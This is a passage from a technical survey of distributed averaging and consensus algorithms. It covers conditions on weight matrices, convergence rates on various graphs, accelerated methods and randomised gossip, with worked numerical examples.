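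The same thing can happen even when the learners are averaging. In a ring of four learners, each one might replace its value with the average of its two neighbours' values. Starting from (12, 0, 0, 0), the values become (0, 6, 0, 6), then (6, 0, 6, 0), and alternate between these two states forever. The mean is always 3, but no learner ever holds 3. Here the eigenvector for −1 is (1, −1, 1, −1).

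The ring of four is the smallest interesting case of an example by Olfati-Saber and colleagues, in which there are two groups of m learners and each learner is linked to everyone in the other group but to no one in its own. A graph is bipartite if its learners can be split into two groups with no links within either group. If every learner in the example gives its own value the same weight as each neighbour's, the eigenvalue −1 changes to −(m − 1)/(m + 1). This is −1/3 for the ring of four, and the values go from (12, 0, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 0, 4) and then to (4, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67). For two groups of 50, it is −0.96. The learners now reach the mean, but much of the swapping remains because each learner's own value is only one of the 51 it averages.

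A disconnected graph fails in another way. If learners 2 and 3 lose their link and each remaining pair uses weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the values (12, 0, 0, 0) approach (6, 6, 0, 0). The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) doesn't change from round to round, so it is a second eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Subtracting J removes only the eigenvalue that belongs to (1, 1, 1, 1), so ρ(W − J) is again 1. No choice of weights can fix this, which is why the spectral condition also requires a connected graph.

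### Negative weights

None of the three conditions requires positive weights. Xiao and Boyd present this as an advance on the theory of Markov chains, where the weights are probabilities. In a network of 8 learners and 17 links, the symmetric weights that reduce disagreement fastest include −0.1 on the link between the two middle learners, a choice Xiao and Boyd describe as not obvious.

With negative weights, a learner's value can leave the range of the starting values. Suppose each learner on the line gives a weight of 0.55 to each neighbour. The middle learners must then give −0.1 to their own values for their rows to sum to one. From (0, 12, 0, 0), one round gives (6.6, −1.2, 6.6, 0), which puts learner 2 below every starting value. DeGroot's shrinking-range argument therefore does not apply. The learners still all converge to 3, because the eigenvalues other than 1 are 0.68, −0.10 and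 −0.88, all less than 1 in absolute value.

Larger weights can make the disagreement grow. If each learner gives a weight of 1 to each neighbour, learners 2 and 3 must give a weight of −1 to their own values, and W has an eigenvalue of −2.41. Starting from (12, 0, 0, 0), the values become (0, 12, 0, 0), then (12, −12, 12, 0), then (−12, 36, −24, 12), while the mean stays at 3. Non-negative weights prevent this growth.

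### Non-negative weights

If no weight is negative, the row and column conditions together make W doubly stochastic. The spectral condition then simplifies to the requirement that W be primitive, as Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García state in *Distributed Average Consensus in Digraphs*. A non-negative matrix is primitive if some power of it has no zeros. This property also guaranteed agreement in DeGroot's model.

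If Wᵗ approaches J, each of its entries approaches 1/n, so after enough rounds no entry is zero. Conversely, if some power of W has no zero entries, the spectral condition follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem.

In this form, the conditions can be checked without calculating eigenvalues. On a connected graph with two-way links, they hold if the two learners on each link give each other's values the same positive weight and every learner has a positive weight left over for its own value, out of a total of one. The rows of W then sum to one by construction, and so do the columns, because W is symmetric. W is also primitive, because every learner gives its own value some weight. The line with weights of 1/3 passes this test, but the ring with weights of 1/2 fails because it leaves no weight for the learners' own values.

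Symmetry is convenient but not necessary. Chen and colleagues point out that W can be asymmetric and still meet all three conditions, even if all links are two-way. Whether W is symmetric affects how quickly disagreement shrinks in any one round.

### The long-run rate and the worst single round

Xiao and Boyd distinguish two measures of speed. The first, the contraction factor ρ(W − J), is the average factor per round by which the distance from the mean shrinks over a long run, from the worst possible start. The second is the largest possible ratio between the distance after a round and the distance before it. This equals the spectral norm ‖W − J‖₂, the largest factor by which W − J can stretch any vector.

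The spectral radius is never larger than the spectral norm, and for a symmetric matrix the two are equal. On the line with weights of 1/3, both are 0.80. The distances in the table shrink by factors of 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80 in the first three rounds. The early rounds shrink the distance faster because they remove the parts of the disagreement with smaller eigenvalues. No round can multiply the distance by more than 0.80.

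For an asymmetric W, the gap between the two measures can be as wide as possible. In a set of lecture slides, Bullo, Cortés and Martínez (2008) give this example of a primitive matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **3** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

It is also doubly stochastic. Starting from (6, 6, 0, 0), the first round gives (6, 0, 6, 0), which is just as far from the mean as before. The second gives (3, 3, 3, 3). Two rounds produce the exact mean from any start because W² = J. The spectral radius of W − J is 0, but its spectral norm is 1.

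The norm gives a guarantee for a single round, while the radius is the better guide when the learners average for many rounds without interruption. Judging this network by the norm alone would suggest that it might never make progress, and judging it by the radius alone would suggest that the disagreement vanishes at once. For a doubly stochastic W, the norm is at most 1, so the disagreement can stay the same for a while but never grow. If W is asymmetric and has negative weights, the disagreement can grow for a few rounds even when the learners eventually reach the mean.

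### Balanced graphs in continuous time

Olfati-Saber and Murray arrived at a parallel result for values that change continuously, such as the speeds of vehicles. Each value moves towards its neighbours' values at the rate

dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x_i),

where a_ij is the non-negative weight of the link that carries information from j to i. Links may run in one direction only, so a_ij and a_ji can differ. In matrix form this is dx/dt = −L x. The Laplacian L now has −a_ij in place of −1, and its diagonal entries are the total weights of each member's incoming links.

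The rows of L sum to zero by definition, so members that agree stay where they are, just as under the row condition. If the graph is strongly connected, the members always converge to agreement. They cannot swap values endlessly as in the two-learner example, because two values that move smoothly towards each other slow down as they get closer and never jump past each other.

That leaves the total. It stays constant from every start only if the columns of L also sum to zero. This happens exactly when the graph is balanced, meaning that for every member the total weight of its incoming links equals the total weight of its outgoing links:

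Σ_j a_ij = Σ_j a_ji.

On a strongly connected graph, the members therefore reach the exact mean from every set of starting values if and only if the graph is balanced. A graph is balanced if all its links are two-way with equal weights in both directions, or if it is a one-way ring with equal weights. Murray explains that when all links have the same weight, a graph is balanced if and only if its links can be divided into two-way links and one-way cycles. The changes along each two-way link or cycle add up to zero, so the total stays constant. In a cycle of three members, for example, the changes are (x_2 − x_1), (x_3 − x_2) and (x_1 − x_3).

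Adding a single link can unbalance a network. Suppose the line of four has a weight of 1 on every link, and a new one-way link carries learner 1's value to learner 4. Learner 1 now has one incoming link and two outgoing links, and learner 4 has the reverse. The learners' influences, given by the left eigenvector of L for eigenvalue 0, are now 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Starting from (12, 0, 0, 0), they agree on 4.8 instead of 3. Making the new link two-way turns the line into a ring and restores the mean.

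### Algebraic connectivity as a measure of speed

For a graph with symmetric weights, Olfati-Saber and Murray measure the speed of convergence by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, known as the algebraic connectivity. λ₂ is zero for a disconnected graph. On a connected graph, the distance from the mean shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₂t).

The proof is short. Let δ be the vector of differences from the mean. Its squared length changes at the rate −2δᵀLδ, where δᵀLδ is the sum of the squared differences across the links, weighted by the link weights. The entries of δ sum to zero, and among nonzero vectors with this property, the smallest ratio of δᵀLδ to δᵀδ is λ₂. The squared length therefore falls at a relative rate of at least 2λ₂, and the length at a relative rate of at least λ₂.

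This also shows which kinds of disagreement disappear slowly. On the line of four, λ₂ is 0.59 and its eigenvector is proportional to (2.4, 1, −1, −2.4), so the values slope gradually from one end to the other. Learners respond only to differences between neighbours, which are much smaller here than the difference between the two ends. Closing the line into a ring raises λ₂ to 2.

The number of neighbours is a poor guide to λ₂. Olfati-Saber and colleagues compare two networks of 20 members. In a ring where each member is linked to its four nearest neighbours, λ₂ is 0.48. In a network of randomly placed points, with links between nearby points, λ₂ is only 0.25, even though some members have eight neighbours.

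Olfati-Saber and Murray extend the definition to balanced graphs with one-way links by using the second-smallest eigenvalue of (L + Lᵀ)/2. This matrix is the Laplacian of the graph formed by replacing each one-way link with a two-way link of half the weight. Murray shows simulations of four such balanced graphs with ten members each. This eigenvalue is smallest, at 0.191, for a one-way ring, whose members' values overshoot the mean the most. Adding links raises the eigenvalue to as much as 0.255 and makes the members settle faster.

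Learners that work in rounds can use the same Laplacian by choosing a small step ε and setting W = I − εL, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of L then becomes an eigenvalue 1 − ελ of W. The line with weights of 1/3 has ε = 1/3, so its contraction factor is 1 − 0.59/3 ≈ 0.80.

The number of rounds needed depends on the largest eigenvalue of L as well as on λ₂, because the largest eigenvalue limits how large ε can be. A star of 100 learners has λ₂ = 1, which is higher than the line's, but its largest eigenvalue is 100. If ε is 0.02 or more, 1 − 100ε is −1 or lower and the learners never converge. With any smaller ε, the contraction factor is above 0.98.

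Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that on a strongly connected graph any ε below 1/Δ is safe, where Δ is the largest total weight of any member's incoming links. They warn that some earlier researchers wrongly allowed ε = 1/Δ. In a one-way ring with weights of 1, each learner would then discard its own value and copy its neighbour's, so the starting values would travel around the ring forever.

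## From 2003: choosing the weights, and how the graph sets the speed

Learners on the same graph can reach the exact mean with many different tables of weights, but some tables need far fewer rounds than others. Methods for choosing weights also differ in what a learner has to know, from its neighbours' degrees to the layout of the whole network.

### One weight for every link

The simplest recipe is the earlier rule W = I − εL, which gives every link the same weight, now written α. Xiao and Boyd work out the best α. Let λ_min be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of L and λ_max the largest. Since the eigenvalues of W are 1 − αλ, the contraction factor is the larger of

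1 − αλ_min and αλ_max − 1.

Both are below one for any α between 0 and 2/λ_max. Raising α lowers the first expression and raises the second, so the learners converge fastest when the two are equal, which happens at

α = 2/(λ_max + λ_min).

On the line of four, L has eigenvalues 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Any α below 0.586 therefore works, and the best is 2/(3.41 + 0.59) = 1/2. The contraction factor is then 0.707, and 20 rounds are enough to reduce the distance from the mean a thousandfold from any start. With weights of 1/3, the factor is 0.805 and the same reduction takes 32 rounds. (The number of rounds is ln 1000 divided by ln(1/factor), rounded up.)

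No other fixed W does better on this line. The first row and the first column each have only two entries that can differ from zero, and both include w_11, so w_12 must equal w_21. Repeating the argument along the line shows that W must be symmetric, and 0.707 is the smallest possible factor among symmetric tables.

The best α depends on the eigenvalues of L, and therefore on the whole graph. A learner that knows only the largest degree in the network, d_max, can use α = 1/d_max. This works unless the graph is bipartite and all its learners have the same degree, as in the ring of four whose values alternate forever.

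### Metropolis weights

With a single α, one learner with many neighbours forces a small weight on everybody. Metropolis weights limit the damage to that learner's own links:

w_ij = 1/(1 + max(d_i, d_j)).

Each learner keeps whatever weight is left for its own value. *Recent theoretical advances in decentralized distributed convex optimization* (Gorbunov, Rogozin and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a standard choice. A learner needs only its own degree and its neighbours' degrees, so each learner sends its neighbours a single number once. Both ends of a link compute the same weight, and every learner has some weight left for itself, so W passes the earlier test for reaching the exact mean on any connected graph.

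On the line of four, every link has at least one end with degree 2, so every weight is 1/3. Oreshkin, Coates and Rabbat, in *Optimization and Analysis of Distributed Averaging with Short Node Memory*, give the eigenvalues for a line of n learners:

1/3 + (2/3) cos(πk/n), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

For n = 4 they are 1, 0.805, 0.333 and −0.138, as before.

The name "Metropolis" is not used consistently. Xiao and Boyd leave out the 1 in the denominator and call the result local-degree weights. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017), in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*, call those same weights Metropolis and mostly use a "lazy" version that halves them. On the line of four, the local-degree weights are 1/2 and take 20 rounds, while the lazy weights are 1/4 and take 44. Leaving out the 1 can bring back endless swapping, for instance when the network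 is just two linked learners. The lazy version avoids this because each learner keeps at least half of its own value.

### Optimal weights

Xiao and Boyd also show how to compute the best symmetric weights for a given graph. The problem is to minimise a number s subject to

−sI ⪯ W − J ⪯ sI,

where W is symmetric, its rows sum to one, and it has a zero for every pair of learners without a link. The notation A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalues. The constraint therefore keeps every eigenvalue of W − J between −s and s, and the smallest possible s is the smallest possible contraction factor. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve reliably because it has no false optima. If W may be asymmetric, the problem loses this property and becomes very hard in general.

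Xiao and Boyd's solver handled networks with up to about a thousand links, and a simpler, slower method handled up to a hundred thousand. With either method, one computer needs a full description of the graph to compute the weights, and then has to send each learner its own. It may have to repeat this whenever a link changes.

They compared four recipes on two networks. One is the network of 8 learners and 17 links mentioned earlier. The other has 50 learners at random points in a square, with 200 links between the closest pairs. The table gives the number of rounds needed for a thousandfold reduction, calculated from their results.

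| Weights | What a learner must know | Factor, 8 learners | Rounds | Factor, 50 learners | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-degree, 1/d_max | The largest degree in the network | 0.746 | 24 | 0.971 | 235 |
| Local-degree | Its own and its neighbours' degrees | 0.743 | 24 | 0.949 | 132 |
| Best constant | λ_min and λ_max | 0.655 | 17 | 0.947 | 127 |
| Optimal symmetric | Its row of a centrally computed table | 0.600 | 14 | 0.902 | 67 |

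On the larger network, a rule that uses only the neighbours' degrees is almost as fast as the best constant weight, which requires the eigenvalues of the whole graph. The optimal weights halve the number of rounds.

Many of the optimal weights on the larger network are negative too. A learner that gives its own value negative weight overshoots the average of its neighbours. This makes the slowest patterns of disagreement, those that slope gradually across the network, fade faster, but it makes other patterns flip sign every round and fade more slowly. The solver balances the two effects so that both kinds of pattern fade at the same rate, and on the larger network many eigenvalues are close to 0.902 or −0.902. The line with α = 1/2 has the same balance, with eigenvalues of 0.707 and −0.707.

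A variant of the program also removes links. Xiao and Boyd let the factor on the larger network rise slightly, to 0.910, and minimised the sum of the absolute link weights, which tends to set many of them to zero. This left 96 of the 200 links. A thousandfold reduction then takes up to 74 rounds instead of 67, but total traffic falls by almost half.

### How the number of rounds grows

Averaging takes much longer as a sparse graph grows, even with better weights. Oreshkin and colleagues note that on grids and networks of random points, optimising the weights speeds up averaging by only a constant factor, however large the network.

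The ring shows where the growth comes from. Suppose there are n learners with weights of 1/3, and their values form a single wave around the ring, so that learner i holds cos(2πi/n). A learner's two neighbours then hold values that add up to 2 cos(2π/n) times its own. After one round, every value is therefore multiplied by

1/3 + (2/3) cos(2π/n).

This is the largest eigenvalue below 1, because shorter waves have larger differences between neighbours and fade faster. For small angles, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so the spectral gap is

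(2/3)(1 − cos(2π/n)) ≈ 4π²/(3n²) ≈ 13/n².

A thousandfold reduction takes about 133 rounds for 16 learners and 5,250 for 100. On a line of n learners, the slowest pattern is half a wave instead of a whole one. The gap is therefore about 3.3/n², and the learners need about four times as many rounds.

The random walker from DeGroot's analysis also explains the n². A walker who is equally likely to step left or right needs about n² steps to get n places away, because most steps cancel out. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat use this connection to bound the number of rounds on many kinds of graph by the walker's longest expected travel time between any two learners.

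The next table compares six graphs with Metropolis weights. A torus is a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. An expander has few links per learner but no bottlenecks, so any group of up to half the learners has links to the rest in proportion to its size.

| Graph | Neighbours per learner | Rounds grow like | 16 learners | 100 learners | 1,024 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 or 2 | n² | 536 | 21,000 | 2.2 million |
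| Ring | 2 | n² | 133 | 5,250 | 550,000 |
| Star | 1, or n − 1 for the hub | n | 108 | 688 | 7,070 |
| Torus | 4 | n | 14 | 87 | 896 |
| Expander (Ramanujan) | 4 | constant | at most 61 | at most 61 | at most 61 |
| Complete | n − 1 | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The torus and the expander have the same number of links, but the expander has shortcuts across the network. The bound of 61 rounds is for Ramanujan graphs, which have close to the largest gap possible for their degree. If every learner has d neighbours and all weights are 1/(d + 1), a Ramanujan graph's contraction factor is at most (1 + 2√(d − 1))/(d + 1), or 0.893 for d = 4, however many learners there are. *An exponential-rate consensus-based algorithms for estimation from relative measurements* (2026) uses the same property to keep convergence fast as networks of fixed degree grow.

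Random links also work well. If each pair of learners is linked with probability slightly above (ln n)/n, the graph is very likely to be an expander, according to Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat. They recommend expanders wherever the designer can choose the links. Computers on the internet can use expanders, but radio sensors cannot, because they can only reach nearby devices.

The advantage of an expander appears only in large networks. *Locality, Not Spectral Mixing, Governs Direct Propagation in Distributed Offline Dynamic Programming* (2026) reports gaps of 0.026 for an expander, 0.021 for a grid, about 0.008 for a star and 0.0024 for a ring, all with 64 learners. (The ring and star values match the lazy weights.) At this size, the expander is hardly better than the grid. The expander also needs less traffic than the complete graph only when the network is large. To get a thousandfold reduction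 with 100 learners, each learner sends up to 244 models on the expander but only 99 on the complete graph. With 1,024 learners, each still sends up to 244 on the expander, compared with 1,023 on the complete graph.

Information can cross a star in two rounds, but averaging on it is slow because each link to the hub has a weight of only 1/n. Nedić and colleagues give a bound of order n² for the star, which is looser than necessary. With their lazy weights, the gap is exactly 1/(2(n − 1)), so the number of rounds grows linearly with n. Two stars joined at their hubs need about n² rounds, because all the disagreement between the two halves must cross a single link with a weight of about 1/n.

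The gap measures only how fast the most persistent pattern of disagreement fades. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) shows that when learners train between rounds, the other eigenvalues also affect the speed of training.

### Worst-case bounds

In *On Distributed Averaging Algorithms and Quantization Effects*, Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2007) prove a bound that requires very little information about the graph. If the graph is connected, W is doubly stochastic, every learner gives its own value positive weight, and every non-zero weight is at least η, then reducing disagreement by a given factor takes at most on the order of n²/η rounds.

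The proof tracks V, the sum of the squared distances of the learners' values from their mean. The values are sorted from highest to lowest. Because the graph is connected, some link crosses each gap between consecutive values, and one round reduces V by at least η/2 times the sum of the squared gaps. If the values are scaled so that V = 1, at least one is 1/√n or more from the mean and another lies on the opposite side, so the gaps add up to at least 1/√n. The sum of their squares is smallest when the gaps are all equal, and even then it is more than 1/n². Each round therefore removes at least a fraction η/(2n²) of V.

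For the line of four with weights of 1/3, this bound guarantees a reduction in V of about 1% per round, but the actual reduction is at least 35%. It guarantees a thousandfold reduction in distance after 1,320 rounds, although 32 are enough. However, the number of rounds it gives grows as n²/η, and no bound for this whole class of weights can grow more slowly, because a ring with weights η has a gap of about 4π²η/n².

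If a learner with close to n neighbours weights them all equally, η is about 1/n and the bound becomes n³. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, cite graphs on which plain averaging does take about n³ rounds. They point out that deleting links until only a tree is left reduces this to about n², so having fewer links can speed up averaging, at least in the worst case.

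Metropolis weights can also be as small as 1/n, but they avoid the n³. In *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs and Implications for Decentralized Optimization*, Olshevsky (2014) proves that the lazy version has a gap of more than 1/(71n²) on every connected graph. The constant is again very conservative, since for a line of 100 learners the guaranteed gap is about 1/710,000 and the actual gap is about 1/4,050.

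Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues get the same n² growth with weights that depend on the learners' values. In each round, a learner finds its lowest-valued neighbour and, if that neighbour's value is below its own, offers it a third of the difference. Each learner accepts only the largest offer it receives. Every non-zero weight is therefore at least 1/3, however many neighbours a learner has. On the line, starting from (12, 0, 0, 0), the method gives the same values as Metropolis weights. It suits single numbers better than models, because the lowest neighbour can differ for each of a billion parameters.

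Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show that cleverer weights cannot beat n² on a line. If the values rise steadily from one end to the other, as 1, 2, …, n, one round of averaging changes very little because neighbours differ by only 1. For doubly stochastic weights, their argument gives a gap of at most 6/(n² − 1), so a thousandfold reduction on a line of 100 takes at least 11,500 rounds. Metropolis weights take 21,000 and the best constant weight, 1/2, takes 14,000, so better weights could not improve much on that.

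Their theorem also covers linear rules that converge to a weighted average, provided that no learner's influence is too far below 1/n. Without this condition, the learners could agree after only n − 1 rounds by copying learner 1's value along the line, but the other starting values would have no effect.

Smooth nonlinear rules do not help either. In *A lower bound for distributed averaging algorithms*, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2010) let each learner compute its next value using any differentiable function of its own and its neighbours' current values. They prove that reducing the distance by a factor of 1/ε on a line takes at least (n²/30) ln(1/ε) rounds, which is about 2,300 for 100 learners and a thousandfold reduction. When all the values are close to zero, a smooth rule behaves almost like a linear one, so the limit on linear rules also applies to it. The proof requires smooth functions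 because a learner could otherwise encode many numbers in the digits of one. No such rule can reach the exact mean in a finite number of rounds, though learners that store more than their current value can.

### Remembering the previous value

The lower bounds assume that a learner keeps only its current value. If it also remembers the previous one, it can use the direction in which its value has been moving. One way to do this is Chebyshev acceleration, which Gorbunov and colleagues describe in an equivalent form. After an ordinary first round, the learners compute

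x(t+1) = ω(t+1) W x(t) + (1 − ω(t+1)) x(t−1).

The numbers ω depend on the contraction factor ρ of W. The first is ω(2) = 1/(1 − ρ²/2), and each later one is ω(t+1) = 1/(1 − ρ²ω(t)/4). All of them are greater than one, so each learner moves past the new average, further from its old value. On the line with weights of 1/2, ω(2) is 4/3, ω(3) is 6/5 and ω(4) is about 1.18. The distances below are root mean square distances from the mean.

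| Round | Without memory | Distance | With memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 5.20 | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 3, 0 | 2.12 | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 4.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 3.6, 3.6, 2.4, 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.5, 3, 3, 1.5 | 1.06 | 3.53, 2.82, 2.82, 2.82 | 0.31 |

A thousandfold reduction now takes 9 rounds instead of 20. Ordinary averaging multiplies a pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue λ by λᵗ over t rounds. With memory, the multiplier can be another polynomial in λ of degree t, as long as it equals 1 at λ = 1, which preserves the mean. Suitably scaled Chebyshev polynomials give this speedup because, among these polynomials, they have the smallest maximum absolute value between −ρ and ρ.

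When the gap is small, the number of rounds falls from the order of 1/gap to the order of 1/√gap. On the ring with weights of 1/3, 16 learners need 24 rounds instead of 133, and 100 learners need 149 instead of 5,250. Traffic per round stays the same because each learner still sends only its current model, but each learner has to store a second model.

Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum from optimisation theory, achieves a similar saving. Gorbunov and colleagues explain that averaging with W = I − αL is gradient descent on half the sum of the squared differences across the links. Its speed depends on the ratio χ = λ_max/λ_min, and momentum reduces the number of rounds from the order of χ to the order of √χ, as it does for other functions of this kind.

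Both methods depend on knowing the eigenvalues. Oreshkin and colleagues, who analyse a similar rule with one remembered value, let the learners estimate the second-largest eigenvalue of W themselves. The learners start from random numbers that add up to zero and average them repeatedly, rescaling occasionally so that the numbers don't vanish. Eventually only the slowest-shrinking pattern is left, and the factor by which it shrinks per round is the eigenvalue. In a network of 200 learners at random points, this takes the equivalent of about 600 rounds. Each later run of averaging is about 70 rounds shorter, so the learners make up for those rounds in under ten runs. On a line of n = 200 learners, however, the estimate needed n² rounds instead of 2n, and acceleration is supposed to avoid needing that many. Estimating the eigenvalue is worthwhile there only if the learners average many times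 over the same links.

Olshevsky's method needs no eigenvalues, only a number U that is at least n. Each learner makes a lazy Metropolis update, then moves further in the direction of its latest change, by 1 − 2/(9U + 1) times that change. If U is at most a fixed multiple of n, the number of rounds grows in proportion to n on every connected graph. No method can improve on that growth in the worst case, since information takes n − 1 rounds to cross a line of n learners. U can be a rough estimate. If a network starts with a known number of learners and up to 80% of them fail, the original number can still serve as U because it is at most five times the number remaining.

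The learners need to know very little, but the bound on their convergence time has a large constant. On a line of 100 learners with U = 100, Olshevsky's theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in error after about 13,000 rounds, compared with 28,000 for lazy Metropolis weights alone. Chebyshev acceleration with weights of 1/2 and a known eigenvalue takes 242 rounds. For 1,000 learners, the guarantee is about 130,000 rounds, compared with 2.8 million without momentum.

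Acceleration also assumes that the links stay the same. Ordinary averaging brings the learners closer to the mean on any connected graph, so the graph can safely change between rounds. With momentum, a learner extrapolates from its earlier changes, which may point the wrong way after the graph changes. Gorbunov and colleagues report that the improvement from χ to √χ is impossible to guarantee when the graph can change from round to round, even if it is connected in every round.

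## 2003 to 2019: links that change, run one way or lose messages

The three conditions on W assume that every round uses the same links and that every message arrives intact. In practice, phones lose their connections, a strong radio can reach a weaker one that cannot reach it back, and learners may round their models to save bandwidth. Some of these problems only slow the averaging, while others change the value that the learners agree on, depending mostly on whether the total of the values stays the same.

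### Changing links

If the weights change between rounds, t rounds multiply the starting values by the product W(t−1)⋯W(1)W(0) instead of Wᵗ. The learners reach the exact mean if this product approaches J, so no single round has to meet all three conditions.

Suppose the learners on the line of four talk only in pairs. In odd rounds, learners 1 and 2 average their values, and so do learners 3 and 4. In even rounds, only learners 2 and 3 average theirs. Both kinds of round fail the spectral condition because their links do not connect the whole network, but alternating them works:

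| Round | Pairs that average | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Limit | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An odd round followed by an even one has this combined table:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
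| **2** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **3** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Its rows and columns sum to one, and its eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 0 and 0. In the long run, disagreement therefore halves every two rounds, a factor of 0.707 per round. That equals the best factor for any fixed table on this line, but the pairs average three messages per round instead of six.

Even the column condition can fail in single rounds if later rounds correct the error. Suppose two learners hold 6 and 0. Learner 1 first moves to the average, which gives (3, 0), and learner 2 then copies learner 1, which gives (3, 3). The total falls from 6 to 3 and then returns to 6. In the opposite order, learner 2 copies the 6 and both learners stay at 6. Such methods therefore need a fixed schedule, and some schedules give large networks the exact mean in a fixed number of rounds.

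When nobody can predict the links, the safe course is to keep the total constant in every round. A product of doubly stochastic tables is always doubly stochastic, so the mean then stays the same whatever the order of the rounds. If even one round changes the mean, later correct rounds preserve the error. For example, if the learners on the line use plain averaging in the first round and correct weights afterwards, they converge to 2.5 instead of the true mean.

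The learners also need enough links over time. *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) cites a result that determines how many are enough. A matrix is paracontracting if it shortens every vector that it changes. If the learners use a finite set of such matrices in any order, their values converge, and every matrix that keeps recurring leaves the limit unchanged. On the line, the odd rounds leave the values unchanged only if learners 1 and 2 agree and learners 3 and 4 agree. The even rounds leave them unchanged only if learners 2 and 3 agree. Both kinds of round keep recurring, so all four values must be equal in the limit.

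Symmetric tables are paracontracting if they have no negative weights and every learner gives its own value some weight. A table that makes two learners swap values is not paracontracting, because it turns (6, 0) into (0, 6), which is just as long. With paracontracting tables, the learners reach the exact mean if the links that keep recurring together form a connected graph, a condition known as joint connectivity. The result holds even if the link between learners 2 and 3 appears only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

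However, it would take extremely long. Bounding the speed requires a bound on the waiting time, such as a number B for which the links in any B successive rounds connect everyone. The earlier bound of order n²/η by Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues then becomes B times as large. For changing links, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis also give an averaging algorithm whose number of rounds grows only polynomially with n.

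### Randomised gossip

Boyd and colleagues choose the pairs at random. Each learner has a clock that ticks at random moments, on average once per unit of time. When its clock ticks, learner i contacts neighbour j with probability p_ij, and both replace their values with the average of the two. The learners need no common rounds or schedule. But both learners in a pair must update together, because the total changes if only one does, as it did in the earlier example of two learners that took turns.

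Each exchange uses a random table W, and the speed depends on the expected table W̄, the average of all the possible tables weighted by their probabilities. The argument is short. Let δ be the vector of differences from the mean. Averaging a pair a second time changes nothing, so W² = W, and W is also symmetric. The squared length of δ after the exchange is therefore

δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀWδ.

After each exchange, the expected squared distance from the mean is δᵀW̄δ, which is at most λ₂(W̄) times the squared distance before it, where λ₂(W̄) is the second-largest eigenvalue of W̄.

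If the learners on the line choose among their neighbours with equal probability, an exchange uses each end link with probability 3/8 and the middle link with probability 1/4, because the learner at each end has only one neighbour to contact. This makes λ₂(W̄) about 0.913, which guarantees a thousandfold reduction in root mean square distance after 152 exchanges, or 304 messages. The best fixed weights need 20 rounds, or 120 messages. Some random exchanges are wasted because the same two learners have just averaged with each other.

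Better probabilities help a little. If learners 2 and 3 call each other four times as often as they call the ends, the middle link gets 40% of the exchanges, λ₂(W̄) falls to 0.9 and 132 exchanges are enough. Finding the best probabilities is a semidefinite program, like finding the best symmetric weights, and Boyd and colleagues give a method for the learners to solve it among themselves. On some graphs the gain is unlimited, but on networks of random points with links between nearby ones, the best probabilities improve the averaging time only by a constant factor.

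Because the pairs are random, a guarantee can only hold with high probability. Boyd and colleagues define the averaging time as the number of exchanges after which the distance to the mean, relative to the length of the starting vector, is below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. They prove that this time lies between 0.5 and 3 times ln(1/ε)/ln(1/λ₂(W̄)), so the expected table W̄ determines it to within a factor of six.

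When random pairs average their values, the time needed can still grow as n² on sparse graphs. Zuo (2026) studies a version in *Edge-averaging dynamics on finite graphs* in which every link has its own clock and is active once per unit of time on average. If the starting values have an expected size of at most 1, the average time until the highest and lowest values differ by at most ε is at most of order n² ln(2/ε) on every connected graph, and rings can take that long.

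Slow cases require starting values with a pattern that spans the network. Zuo reports a result by Elboim, Peres and Peretz for starting values drawn independently from the same distribution between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, the expected time then grows only like (ln n)², even on a ring, because most of the disagreement is between nearby learners. This result depends on a looser tolerance, because the last traces of disagreement still fade at the rate set by the spectral gap. Learners whose data varies systematically across the network, for example by region, do not get this speedup.

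### Why one-way links are difficult

With two-way links, the two ends of a link can agree on a weight. This makes W symmetric, so if its rows sum to one, its columns do too. With one-way links, a learner can make its row sum to one by taking a weighted average if it knows whose messages it receives, and can make its column sum to one by dividing its value into shares if it knows how many others receive its messages. Meeting both conditions requires the incoming and outgoing weights to balance at every learner, but a learner cannot tell its senders to change their weights if it has no link back to them.

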